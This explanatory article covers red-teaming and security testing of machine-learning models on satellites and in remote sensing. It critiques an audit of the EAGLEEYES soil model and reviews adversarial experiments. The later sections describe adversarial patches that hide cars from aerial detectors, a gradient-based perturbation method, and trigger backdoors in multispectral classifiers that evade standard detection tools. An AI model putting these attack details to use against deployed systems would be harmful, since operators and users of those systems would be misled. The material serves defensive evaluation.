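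ESA's *Space Attacks and Countermeasures Engineering Shield (SPACE-SHIELD)* is a similar catalogue. When Weber and Franke checked it and SPARTA in January 2024, SPACE-SHIELD had no techniques specific to AI. SPARTA covered sensor spoofing and training data poisoning, including The Aerospace Corporation's example of an attacker who adds images or readings containing a trigger. It had no specific entries for other attacks on AI, such as copying a model by querying it.

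The Aerospace Corporation's *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses* describes how SPARTA version 4.0 has since extended the guidance to ground systems, where many satellite models are trained or run. SPACE-SHIELD covers only spacecraft and their communication links, so it does not cover a poisoned archive on the ground. The overviews of both catalogues give the number of techniques but do not mention AI, and it is unclear whether either catalogue has filled the gaps that Weber and Franke found.

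A team can get the missing attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods that people have used against machine learning systems. ATLAS isn't specific to space, so the team would need to use it with SPARTA. They could use SPARTA to identify how an attacker might get into a ground station, and ATLAS to identify what the attacker might do to the model there. Shigol and colleagues propose combining the two in future work.

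### How far to trust a ranking

FRAME's success rates come from experiments under conditions that the experimenters chose, so they are less certain than they look. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so an estimate for a telemetry model may rest on studies that only loosely match it. Digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that had both, so an attacker who can only change the scene below a satellite will probably do worse than one who can edit the image file.

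ChatGPT extracted the success rates from the publications. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. An error that recorded a 30% success rate as 90% would triple an attack's estimated likelihood. ChatGPT also rewords the questionnaire for each system, and in the satellite version a language model guides the questions about the mission. The wording may affect the answers, so a team could have two people fill in differently worded versions and see whether the ranking changes.

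Shapira and colleagues asked three experts to assess FRAME's results for their six systems, including one that schedules a satellite's radio beams. The experts gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But they had already seen its rankings and discussed them as a group, and people often agree with a plausible answer they are shown. The assessment would have been more convincing if the experts had ranked the attacks themselves before seeing FRAME's output.

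The experts noticed that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs. That number could matter a lot in space. The poisoning attack that appeared for four of the five satellite systems is interactive, meaning the attacker keeps adjusting it after seeing the model's decisions. If the model runs on board, the attacker might have to wait for the satellite's next contact with the ground to see each result, so thousands of attempts could take years.

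The best way to check a threat ranking would be to compare it with records of real attacks on models, but few exist. Attackers have often jammed satellite signals and broken into ground networks, which harms satellite services without targeting a model. Shigol and colleagues say that most uses of machine learning in satellites are still at the stage of simulations or test equipment. A ranking is therefore a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but a red team should keep some time for low-ranked attacks, because a successful one would show that the ranking was wrong.

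### A worked example: cloud screening on board

Suppose a small satellite photographs the Earth and uses a model to filter out cloudy images. Light from the scene reaches the camera's detector, and software corrects and shrinks the image. The model then estimates the cloud cover, and the satellite deletes the image if the estimate is above 70% or stores it for transmission otherwise. On the ground, employees label old images to train new versions of the model, which engineers compress and upload.

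The most likely cause of error in the scene is something natural that looks like cloud, such as snow, smoke or pale desert. Weber and Franke mention that conventional software already needs checks to avoid mistaking bright desert for snow. An attacker could try to imitate cloud, but would have to cover most of the image. The detector may become less sensitive as it ages. An employee could also plant a trigger in the training images. An attack like Firefly wouldn't fool this model, because Firefly interferes with the radio signal after the satellite has selected which images to keep.

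The scores below run from 1 to 5 and are judgements for this imaginary mission. For natural causes, feasibility means how likely they are.

| Rank | Test | Feasibility | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Flaw search*: clear images of snow, smoke and pale ground | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | *Flaw search*: images altered to imitate an ageing detector | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | *Attack simulation*: a trigger planted in the training images | 2 | 5 | 10 |

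The team tests snow first because it returns every winter, and the satellite could keep deleting images of the same mountains. The team has to run this test on the ground with a copy of the model. To support a 1% limit on lost images under the rule of three, it needs about 300 snow images with no errors, and about 300 more each for smoke and pale ground.

To simulate the camera's ageing, testers could darken the images in small steps and add noise until the compressed model makes too many mistakes. They would then compare that level of degradation with what the camera's manufacturer expects over the mission. Ageing has less serious consequences because it is gradual, and operators who notice it can upload a correction.

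For the poisoning test, one tester gets an employee's access to a copy of the training archive. The tester adds a faint pattern to a few hundred clear images, labels them as cloudy and lets the engineers train the model as usual. If the poisoning works, an attacker could get images of a chosen place discarded as cloudy by putting the pattern there. Weber and Franke recommend storing *hashes*, short codes that change when a file changes, away from the training data and checking them before training. That would catch images altered after hashing but not images that arrived already poisoned, so the team should test both cases.

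The order depends on who uses the satellite. If its customers include an intelligence service, a foreign state might well try to recruit an insider. Raising the feasibility score for poisoning from 2 to 4 would bring its product to 20, the same as snow's. A team that used only FRAME would have listed poisoning from the start but left out both flaw searches, because they don't involve an attacker.

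## An audit of a soil model built for a satellite

In 2024 Zaigrajew and colleagues published an audit of EAGLEEYES, a model that estimates four soil properties from hyperspectral images. They wanted to bring red teaming into remote sensing, where few people had used it. Their audit was a *flaw search* that relied mainly on *feature attribution*, which divides a model's prediction among its input features. They found that EAGLEEYES gives similar answers for most fields and does badly on unusual ones, which matters to farmers. They also found that a model using only three of the 1,200 input features was nearly as accurate, but guessing the same value for every field would probably have been about as accurate too.

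### The HYPERVIEW challenge

EAGLEEYES won HYPERVIEW, the soil competition that KP Labs and ESA held in 2022 to find a model for the INTUITION-1 satellite. *Estimating Soil Parameters From Hyperspectral Images* (Nalepa, Tulczyjew and colleagues, 2024) reports that 159 teams registered and 46 submitted predictions.

The dataset has 2,886 patches, each an image of one field. The organisers gave the teams laboratory results for 1,732 patches to train on and kept the results for the other 1,154 secret. Each patch has 150 wavelength bands between 462 and 942 nanometres, a range that covers most visible light and some of the near-infrared. Each pixel in the aircraft's images covers a 2-metre square of ground.

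The laboratory results also have weaknesses. Between August and November 2020, people took soil samples along a zigzag path through each field and mixed that field's samples before analysis. The aircraft flew the following March, so if a farmer fertilised a field in between, its laboratory result was out of date. The fields belonged to three farmers, who may have sampled the soil in slightly different ways.

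The organisers scored each model by dividing its mean squared error for each soil property by the error from always guessing the training set's average, then averaging the four ratios. A perfect model scores 0, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 1. EAGLEEYES won with 0.795, so its squared error was on average only about 20% lower than that of a baseline that ignores the images. The runner-up scored 0.808, and the fifth team 0.896.

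During the competition, teams could see their scores on half of the test set, and the winning team, EAGLEEYES, submitted 67 times. ECSS advises against such repeated testing, but it seems to have done little harm here. EAGLEEYES scored 0.781 on the visible half and 0.789 on the whole set, and teams with about half as many submissions had similar gaps between the two scores.

### How EAGLEEYES works

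EAGLEEYES averages all the pixels in a patch, which leaves one brightness value for each of the 150 bands. It then derives 1,200 features from this average spectrum. Some are gradients, which describe how steeply the brightness changes from one band to the next. Others come from wavelet and Fourier transforms, which describe the spectrum's shape as a combination of waves. The full version adds 1,200 spatial features, which describe patterns across the patch.

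A *random forest*, which is a collection of decision trees, then estimates each soil property. Each tree sorts fields into groups using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain gradient is above 0.1. The tree's estimate for a new field is the average laboratory result of the training fields in the same group, and the forest averages the estimates of all its trees. The forest therefore cannot predict a value outside the range of its training data, and the averaging pulls its predictions for extreme fields towards the middle of that range.

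Nalepa and colleagues write that the winning entry combined random forests with a *nearest-neighbour* method, which looks up the most similar training fields. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe EAGLEEYES as four random forests, one per property, so they may not have audited the exact version that won. They examined it with and without spatial features, on both the original 150-band data and a 192-band version that matches the satellite's camera.

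### What flew on INTUITION-1

Zaigrajew and colleagues write in their abstract that EAGLEEYES "served as an inspiration" for the model on board the INTUITION-1 satellite, but in the main text they write that it "was set for deployment" there.

Deployment was certainly the plan. According to DKRZ's *Team EagleEyes wins ML challenge* (2022), the prize was to have the algorithm run on the satellite, which was worth about €50,000, and the winners were going to adapt it for launch with KP Labs. (DKRZ is the German Climate Computing Centre, where two of the winners worked.)

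INTUITION-1 launched on 11 November 2023. KP Labs announced the satellite's first images in April 2024, in *First Hyperspectral Images Processed by AI On-Board Intuition-1 Satellite* (2024). At about the same time, Nalepa and colleagues described the satellite's first real-world application as soil analysis "built upon the results of the HYPERVIEW challenge". That description could mean EAGLEEYES itself or a new model that borrowed from it.

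No public account seems to confirm that EAGLEEYES ran in orbit, so "inspiration" is the safer description. Operators can update the models in orbit, according to KP Labs' *Intuition-1 a synthesis of knowledge and vision*, so the software may also have changed since launch. The audit's findings therefore apply to the competition model and may not hold for whatever the satellite runs.

### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

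The audit used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. Imagine that the model learns the features' values one at a time. Each new value changes the prediction, and the size of the change depends on what the model already knows. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order:

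φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, x is the field, i is the feature, p is the number of features, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model receives only the features in S. The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

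Suppose a model estimates phosphorus from two features, a and b. It predicts 40 with neither feature, 46 with only a, 42 with only b, and 50 with both. Feature a raises the prediction by 6 if it is added first (46 − 40) and by 8 if it is added second (50 − 42), so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Feature b raises it by 2 if added first and by 4 if added second, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values add up to 10, the difference between the prediction with both features (50) and the prediction with neither (40).

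With 1,200 features there are 2¹²⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to check one by one. The TreeSHAP method makes this unnecessary for models built from decision trees, such as random forests.

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. To find which features matter overall, Zaigrajew and colleagues summed each feature's absolute values across all fields. To measure the influence of a group of features, such as all those from one wavelength, they added the group's values with their signs, so opposite effects can cancel out. If one feature raises a prediction by 5 and another from the same wavelength lowers it by 5, the wavelength appears to have no influence. In *Opening the Black-Box*, a review of explanation methods in remote sensing, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) warn that simple ways of combining explanations of single predictions can lead to wrong conclusions.

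A large Shapley value shows that the model relies on a feature. It doesn't show that the feature has anything to do with phosphorus.

### The steps of the audit

Zaigrajew and colleagues started with the *residuals*, the differences between the predictions and the laboratory results. These averaged about zero, so the model didn't overestimate or underestimate overall, but many were large. About 90% of the predictions fell within a narrow range, so the model did badly on fields with unusual soil, which make up less than 5% of the data.

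They then calculated Shapley values and found that the models relied mainly on less than 1% of the features. They plotted how two of these features affected the phosphorus estimate. The most important feature's influence peaked when the feature reached 2 and then levelled off, so it couldn't help the model tell apart fields with values above 2. A less important feature seemed to matter mostly for a few odd fields, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised those fields.

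Next they grouped the features by wavelength and type of transformation, and drew a chart with one on each axis. This chart is probably the most reusable part of the audit, because a specialist in soil spectra can read it without knowing what the 1,200 features are. The important features were spread across the spectrum. Gradients had much more influence than the other transformations, and the versions of the model that included spatial features relied heavily on those features.

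Based on these findings, they hypothesised that EAGLEEYES makes a simple estimate from a few features, which keeps its predictions in a narrow range, and then adjusts the estimate using what it memorised about odd fields. To test whether it relies on few features, they trained new models on only the most influential ones. Three features out of 1,200 were enough to bring the average error within 4% of the original model's. With the satellite's bands they needed 3 of 1,490, and with spatial features 5 of 2,400 or 6 of 3,026, to keep errors no more than 5% higher.

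### A comparison with guessing the average

Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't compare these models with the simplest one possible, which ignores the image and always predicts the training average. Nalepa and colleagues calculated that model's error on the competition's test set. The table shows their results next to the audit's. Each number is a mean absolute error, so lower is better.

| Soil property | Average guess (Nalepa and colleagues) | Winning entry (Nalepa and colleagues) | 1,200 features (audit) | 3 features (audit) |
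|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 21.6 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Potassium | 45.0 | 37.8 | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| Magnesium | 30.5 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| Acidity (pH) | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 0.213 |

Both audited models did worse than simply predicting the average for all four properties. If the test fields were the same, that average, which uses no features, beat a model with 1,200 features, so it is not surprising that three features did nearly as well as the full set.

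But the test fields may not have been the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention the 1,154 test patches but don't say whether they had the secret laboratory results for them. Researchers without those results have to hold back some of the 1,732 training patches for testing, as *Physics-Informed Spectral Modeling for Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) did with 608 of them. On a test set of 350 fields, for instance, chance could move the average guess's phosphorus error by about 2.3 in either direction, enough to put it above 22.6.

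Even with this allowance, the full model in the audit was probably not much better than the average guess. It was also a good deal worse than the winning entry, and the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. The missing nearest-neighbour part may explain the gap. Adding a row for the average guess would have taken a few minutes and shown whether the model had learned enough for its features to be worth studying.

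### Other doubts about the three features

Even if the full model had been much better than a guess, three features might have been enough, because the others are largely redundant. Soil that is bright at 600 nanometres is nearly always bright at 603. All 1,200 features also come from the same 150 brightness values, so they can't contain more information than those values. Each Fourier feature depends on the whole spectrum, so a model with 0.25% of the features may still use a large part of the spectrum.

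Shapley values can make redundant features look necessary. Suppose that features a and b are exact copies, and that the model predicts 40 if it is given neither and 50 if it is given either or both. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 5, although removing one of them would not change the prediction.

Training a new model also doesn't test the hypothesis. It shows that three features are enough to build a similarly accurate model, but the original model may still depend on many others. The auditors could have tested this by shuffling the other 1,197 features between fields and running the original model again. If its predictions had hardly changed, that would have shown that it depends on the three. Höhl and colleagues similarly distinguish *feature selection*, which reduces a model's inputs to reduce computation or improve accuracy, from explanation, which concerns an existing model.

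The auditors could also have trained some models on three randomly chosen features. If those had done as well, choosing features by their Shapley values would have been no better than choosing at random. This seems quite possible, given how well the average guess does.

Zaigrajew and colleagues supported their claim of similar performance with a two-sample *t-test*, which checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce. The test found no significant difference, but this can happen either because two models are equally good or because the test is too weak to detect a difference.

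They report no sample size or margin of error, but we can estimate how weak the test was. Suppose it compared phosphorus errors on all 1,154 test fields, and that the errors varied as much as the winning entry's did, with a standard deviation of about 21. The standard error of the difference would be 21 × √(2/1,154), or about 0.87. The small model's error was 0.7 higher, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 lower to 2.4 higher. The winning entry beat the average guess by only 2.6, so the test could easily have missed the loss of nearly all of that gain.

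An *equivalence test* would be better. The auditors would first choose the largest loss of accuracy they could accept, such as 0.5, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss was below it. They should also compare the two models field by field. Both models make larger errors on the same fields, so the differences between them vary much less than the errors do, which would make the interval narrower.

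A small model suits a satellite's computer, and a person can check three features by hand. But Zaigrajew and colleagues report only average errors for their small models. They don't say whether these models also keep their predictions in a narrow range or how well they perform on unusual fields. The small models may well have the same flaw as the original, since their average errors are about the same.

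### Why the predictions fall in a narrow range

The narrow range is the audit's most useful finding, because it affects the fields where a farmer most needs a good estimate. The average pH in the test set is 6.8. A model that always answers 6.8 has an average error of only 0.2, but it would be wrong by 1.3 on the most acidic field, which has a pH of 5.5.

Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the model is *underfitting*, meaning that it has failed to learn patterns that are there in the data. Another possibility is that the images contain little information about these soil properties. A model that tries to minimise its squared error should then stay close to the average. If it makes the best possible use of its information, its predictions vary less than the true values by a fixed amount:

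standard deviation of predictions = √R² × standard deviation of true values

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. For phosphorus, the winning entry's R² was 0.15, and the true values had a standard deviation of about 31. Even an ideal model with that R² would have predictions with a standard deviation of only 12. About 90% of its predictions would fall between roughly 50 and 90, although the true values ran from 5 to 309. Spreading the predictions out further would increase the average error.

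The competition results suggest that the errors come from the data. Nalepa and colleagues found that the top five entries all had the same pattern of errors, with the largest on fields rich in phosphorus, potassium or magnesium, which were rare in the training set. The EAGLEEYES team also tried a large neural network, which did slightly worse than their forests. Magnesium may not have a clear signature in the wavelengths that the camera records. In 2025, the model in *Physics-Informed Spectral Modeling for Hyperspectral Imaging* reached an average error score of 0.721, with a margin of 0.064. This is better than 0.795 if the scale is the same, but it comes from a different set of test fields and is still a modest result.

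A red team can report the narrow range without knowing the cause, but the repair depends on the cause. If the model is underfitting, engineers can train a better one. If the images lack the information, the operator needs better measurements or has to warn farmers not to rely on the estimates for unusual soil.

The auditors looked for the cause of the largest errors by comparing Shapley values for fields that the model badly overestimated, badly underestimated and got almost exactly right. The same features appeared in all three groups, in different orders of importance. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this made it hard to attribute the errors to particular features, and that studying individual cases taught them nothing general about the model or the data. So the explanations didn't help identify the cause of the errors, which is what a red team would most want to know. The residuals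 had already revealed the flaw, and plotting them requires only the predictions and the laboratory results.

Counterfactual explanations, which show what changes to an input would change the model's answer, might have helped more. *Graphical Introduction to eXplainable AI Techniques for Space Applications* (2025), a guide from the same ESA-funded project as the catalogue of security risks, also covers them. If a tiny change to one band moved a phosphorus estimate from 60 to 90, a tester could check whether the camera's ordinary noise is large enough to have the same effect.

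### A lead the auditors could have followed

Nalepa and colleagues found that the EAGLEEYES errors differed significantly between the three farmers. The organisers had kept the farmers' identities from the teams, but a model might still learn to recognise a farm from the colour of its soil or the way the farmer ploughs. It could then predict that farm's usual potassium level without detecting any potassium. This would work well in the competition if fields from each farm were in both the training and test sets, but it would fail on a fourth farm.

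The potassium results fit this suspicion. The team that came second found that, of the four properties, potassium had the weakest correlations with brightness in any band, all close to zero. Yet EAGLEEYES explained potassium best, with an R² of 0.27. This is far from proof, because the model may have found a more complicated relationship that simple correlations miss. The organisers could check by training the model on two farmers' fields and testing it on the third's.

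About a third of the patches are only 11 by 11 pixels, or 22 metres across. Each covers around a twentieth of a hectare, but Nalepa and colleagues say the smallest field is half a hectare. If these patches show only a corner of a field, their laboratory results describe mostly soil outside the patch. A red team should ask the organisers whether this is the case before it blames the model for errors on small patches.

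### How far to trust explanations of satellite models

Explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) tested five explanation methods on models that label the land in satellite and aerial images, using three datasets and ten measures of explanation quality. The results apply only indirectly to EAGLEEYES because the study didn't test Shapley values and its models chose labels instead of estimating quantities.

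Two of the methods hide part of an image and measure how the prediction changes. In one example, a model predicted with 90% confidence that a scene contained farmland. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the model's confidence rose to 99%. Plenty of farmland was still visible, and the training data probably contained no black rectangles, so the model's response to one meant little. They point out that black makes even less sense outside visible light, because some near-infrared radiation is always present and a value of zero in that band describes an impossible scene.

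Shapley values have a similar weakness, because calculating v(S) requires substitute values for the features that the model doesn't know. If the software fills in one band without considering its neighbours, it creates a spectrum that no soil could produce, and the explanation then describes how the model responds to that impossible spectrum. The formula in the audit avoids this by averaging over values that are plausible given the known features. But Zaigrajew and colleagues mention that other choices exist for correlated features, and they don't say which one they used.

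Klotz and colleagues also found problems with measures of explanation quality. *Faithfulness* measures, which check whether the supposedly important parts of an image affect the prediction, have the same difficulty with hidden parts. Measures of whether an explanation points to the right place were unreliable when a type of land covered much of the image. Two kinds of measure were more stable. One checks whether an explanation stays much the same after a slight change to the image, and the other checks whether it changes, as it should, when someone scrambles the model.

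Few researchers use any of these measures. Klotz and colleagues note that only 16 of the roughly 200 publications Höhl's team reviewed tested their explanations quantitatively, and most of the others relied on people judging whether an explanation looked right. An auditor who expects a model to use a certain wavelength may too easily accept a chart that highlights it.

*Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) compares Shapley values with three other methods on a model that sorts soils by fertility from their X-ray spectra. The methods differed in detail but mostly agreed on the most important parts of the spectrum. These results could be checked against chemistry, because the spectra contain a signal from calcium, which is directly related to the fertility measure. Agreement between methods would mean less for EAGLEEYES, because there may be no clear magnesium signal to find.

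Planting a flaw would be a more direct test. Testers could make one band slightly brighter in every training image of a phosphorus-rich field, train a new forest, and ask an auditor who doesn't know about the change to use Shapley values to look for problems. Until someone does this, Shapley values are best treated as a source of suspicions that the red team must test on the model.

### Satellite images and the second competition

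The audit did not test EAGLEEYES on a new region or sensor. Even the 192-band data show the same fields on the same day. eoPortal's *Intuition-1* gives the width of the satellite's pixels as 25 metres, so each one covers as much ground as 156 pixels from the aircraft. The smallest patches in the dataset would fit inside a single satellite pixel, leaving no spatial pattern for the model to use. The versions with spatial features relied on them heavily, so a test at the satellite's resolution would have been an obvious next step.

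The organisers' next competition used real satellite images and included red teaming in the rules. *HYPERVIEW 2*, from ESA's Earth observation research laboratory Φ-Lab, opened in May 2025 and asked teams to estimate boron, copper, zinc, iron, sulphur and manganese in soil. The data covered 1,876 fields for training and 1,888 for testing. Teams could train on images from an aircraft, but for the test fields they had only satellite images, from the Italian satellite PRISMA and the European Sentinel-2. The average field was 2 by 2 pixels in the PRISMA images.

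In September, the organisers planned to give every team up to five of the best models. ESA Φ-Lab told the teams to use explanation methods to "investigate, validate and 'red-team'" these models and their own best one. Judges would score the analyses with a questionnaire, and a team's final position would be the average of its ranks for accuracy and analysis.

The scoring gave red teaming as much weight as accuracy, which is unusual for a machine learning competition. But the sample questions that ESA Φ-Lab published rewarded good method more than real discoveries. They covered whether the techniques were reproducible, unbiased, correctly interpreted and new. None covered whether the team had found a genuine flaw or how much it would matter to a farmer, and a new technique could earn as many points as a correct interpretation. The teams also had to compare their own model's robustness with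 that of their rivals' models, so they had a reason to look harder for flaws in the other models.

The workshop for presenting the results took place in Bologna in October 2025 (PUT Vision, *EASi Workshop at ECAI-2025*, 2025). The organisers don't seem to have published the teams' findings, and no second audit of EAGLEEYES seems to have appeared. The teams' reports could be valuable because several groups were supposed to examine the same models separately. If they reported the same flaws, that would be good evidence that explanation methods can find them. If each group reported something different, that would suggest the findings depend more on the analyst than on the model.

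## Experiments that attack or degrade satellite image models

The EAGLEEYES audit looked for failures in existing data. Other researchers have deliberately changed a model's input and measured the damage, using posters on car roofs, doctored training images, forged satellite signals and simulated spacecraft. Most of these experiments are *attack simulations*, which show that a failure can occur under stated conditions but usually don't show how likely those conditions are on a mission.

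### The common design

The experimenter fixes a model, decides which changes to the input are allowed and how to measure the damage, and then has a computer search for the worst allowed change. For an image, the usual problem is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The change to the image, δ, has one number δᵢ for each pixel in each band. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of about 2.5 levels out of 255 in an ordinary digital photograph, which hardly anyone would notice.

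With white-box access, the experimenter can calculate the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the effect on the loss of making each pixel slightly brighter. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.01. FGSM brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second, which raises the loss by about 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035. This figure is approximate because the gradient changes as the pixels change.

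A good experiment also tries random changes of the same size as the attack's. An attack does more damage because its changes all act to raise the loss, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. If n pixel values matter equally, FGSM raises the loss by roughly √n times as much as random noise typically would. A colour image of 480 by 270 pixels has 388,800 values, so the ratio is about 620. A model that copes well with noise can therefore fail under a much smaller deliberate change. If random changes do nearly as much damage as optimised ones, the red team should instead report that the model is generally fragile.

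A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the search may also miss the most damaging change. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, searched for patterns that hide cars from a detector, and penalised abrupt changes of colour within a pattern. The pattern found with a light penalty cut the detector's confidence by 81%, but the one found with no penalty cut it by only 33%. Removing the penalty can't make the best available pattern any less damaging on the images used for the search, so either the search missed that pattern or it found one that worked less well on the test images.

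### Hiding cars in image files

The earliest experiments only edited image files. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two. In 2018, Czaja and colleagues attacked a model that classifies aerial images, and in 2020, den Hollander and colleagues attacked one that detects objects in them. Neither team printed its patterns and photographed them from the air. Czaja's team discussed how the atmosphere might interfere but didn't investigate it much.

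Du and colleagues tested both digital and physical attacks on YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, which they trained on 20,306 overhead images to find cars. They assumed the attacker had white-box access and several hundred photographs of the place where the cars would be. One pattern was a poster for the car's roof, measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, to lay on the ground around the car.

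The search minimised the detector's highest *objectness score*, which is its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it has found an object. Du and colleagues randomly resized, rotated and brightened the patterns during the search so that they would work outdoors, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. In edited images of a side street, the scores fell on average by 71% with the roof pattern and 81% with the strips. Random patterns of the same sizes lowered them by 29% and 22%, respectively.

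Woo and Lee repeated the digital test with nearly the same set-up and also reported mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors that penalizes both missed objects and false detections. Without a pattern, the detector scored 56.2%.

| Pattern added to the images | Score with a random pattern | Score with an optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% |
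| Two strips beside the car | 39.7% | 10.9% |

Woo and Lee conclude that most of the damage came from the optimised patterns rather than from covering part of the scene. This fits the results for the two strips, but not for the roof. A random roof pattern lowered the detector's score by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one, so nearly three-quarters of the damage required no optimisation. A busy advertisement on a van's roof might well confuse this detector too.

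The choice of success measure also affected one of their main conclusions. Both teams tried adding artificial snow, rain and fog during the search, and both decided that this didn't help, because the resulting patterns lowered objectness scores less. But in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, the detector was less accurate against the pattern developed in artificial bad weather. Accuracy is probably the better measure, because people who rely on a car count care about missed cars. A red team should choose its measure before it sees the results.

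### Photographing the patterns from the air

Du and colleagues then printed the optimised patterns and put them on and around three cars. They filmed from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how far the objectness scores fell.

| Place and pattern | Random, digital | Optimised, digital | Optimised, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
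| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |

(In their text, Du and colleagues give the overall range for printed patterns as 25% to 85%, but the largest fall in their own results is 80%.)

The roof pattern worked about as well in the street as it had on a computer. The strips around the car generally did worse outdoors, though they had been the stronger pattern digitally. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips must be in exactly the right place relative to the car, whereas a poster on the roof moves with it. In one example, the strips still lowered a car's score from 0.91 to 0.29, well below the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used for a detection.

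Du and colleagues did not print any random patterns for comparison. In the car park, the scores of two of the three cars fell by 25% and 49%, less than the 51% drop that a random pattern caused in digital tests, so any large sheet of paper on the roof might have had the same effect. The team filmed thousands of frames, but frames of the same car are far from independent, so the effective sample size is closer to three. Civil aviation approval and staff time made additional flights expensive.

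The table of physical results in Woo and Lee's paper uses the same data as Du and colleagues, so the two papers report a single field experiment.

### Between a drone and a satellite

Du and colleagues say their results show a realistic threat to satellite imagery. However, a satellite is several hundred kilometres up, and an attack that works digitally or at low altitude may be less effective from that height.

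Pixel size is probably the biggest obstacle. The sharpest satellite images have pixels about 25 centimetres across. The roof poster would cover roughly 5 by 3 of them, and the strips would be narrower than one pixel, so nearly all of the pattern would blur into a few average colours. The attackers designed the roof pattern at 200 by 160 pixels. For a satellite to capture that much detail, the sheet would have to measure 50 by 40 metres. A sheet that size might fit on a warehouse but would attract attention.

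The atmosphere scatters sunlight into the camera, which reduces contrast. If 70% of the light from the ground gets through, a brightness difference of 0.4 between two parts of a pattern shrinks to 0.28. Du and colleagues prepared their patterns for contrast between 80% and 120% of normal, so a drop to 70% would be outside that range.

Satellites also often view the ground at an angle. A car 1.5 metres tall, seen from 30 degrees off vertical, hides about 0.87 metres of the ground behind it, which is enough to cover a 20-centimetre strip completely.

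Printed attacks are even harder against a camera with many bands. The penalty on unprintable colours covers only red, green and blue. Ink that looks black to the eye can be bright in the near-infrared, so a pattern designed for three bands may look quite different in the others.

Finally, ground software resamples, corrects and compresses images before a model receives them. Averaging blocks of four pixels halves random-looking changes, because increases and decreases partly cancel out. EAGLEEYES averages all the pixels in a field, which would remove fine patterns, so an attacker would have to shift the colour of the whole field.

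An attacker who knows about these steps can include them in the search, as Du and colleagues did with rotation and brightness, and one who can edit the file after processing avoids them all. Digital results are therefore most relevant to insiders and to intruders in a ground station, and a red team should state which of these it assumes.

### Backdoors in images with many bands

An attacker who controls training can create a weakness instead of searching for one. In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) simulated an outside company that trains a model for a customer. The customer tests the model on some private, clean images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. This *attack simulation* gives the attacker very generous access, although small firms and local governments sometimes outsource training.

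The models sorted images from EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, into ten classes such as pasture, highway and river. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has 13 spectral bands. The attackers put a white square in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelled them as rivers.

The backdoor worked on every image with the trigger, even when the square covered only 2 by 2 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The poisoned models classified 91% to 93% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% for a model without a backdoor, so they would all have passed the customer's test. A larger network gave much the same result.

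Islam and colleagues then tried to find the backdoors with methods developed for ordinary photographs. Several of these methods search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class. A class that needs a suspiciously small pattern is probably the attacker's target. Four methods, each tried on nine sizes of square, found only 6 of the 36 backdoors, and in two of those six cases the method returned more than one possible target.

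The measured detection rate for this kind of backdoor is only 17%, so a customer learns very little when one of these methods finds nothing.

Images with many bands also give attackers more places to hide a backdoor. In a second version, the attackers put the square only in the six bands that a clean model relied on most to recognise rivers, and the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. A defence called STRIP, which alters each incoming image in various ways and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, caught six of nine backdoors when the square was in every band, but only three of nine in the second version. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by saying that no method could defend against the new version, though three of nine is still a poor detection rate.

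The backdoor was also hard to remove. Islam and colleagues reconstructed the trigger with a method called Neural Cleanse and retrained the model to ignore it. When the square was in every band, this usually brought the attack's success rate below 50%. When it was in only the six chosen bands, the attack still worked at least 72% of the time for eight of the nine sizes.

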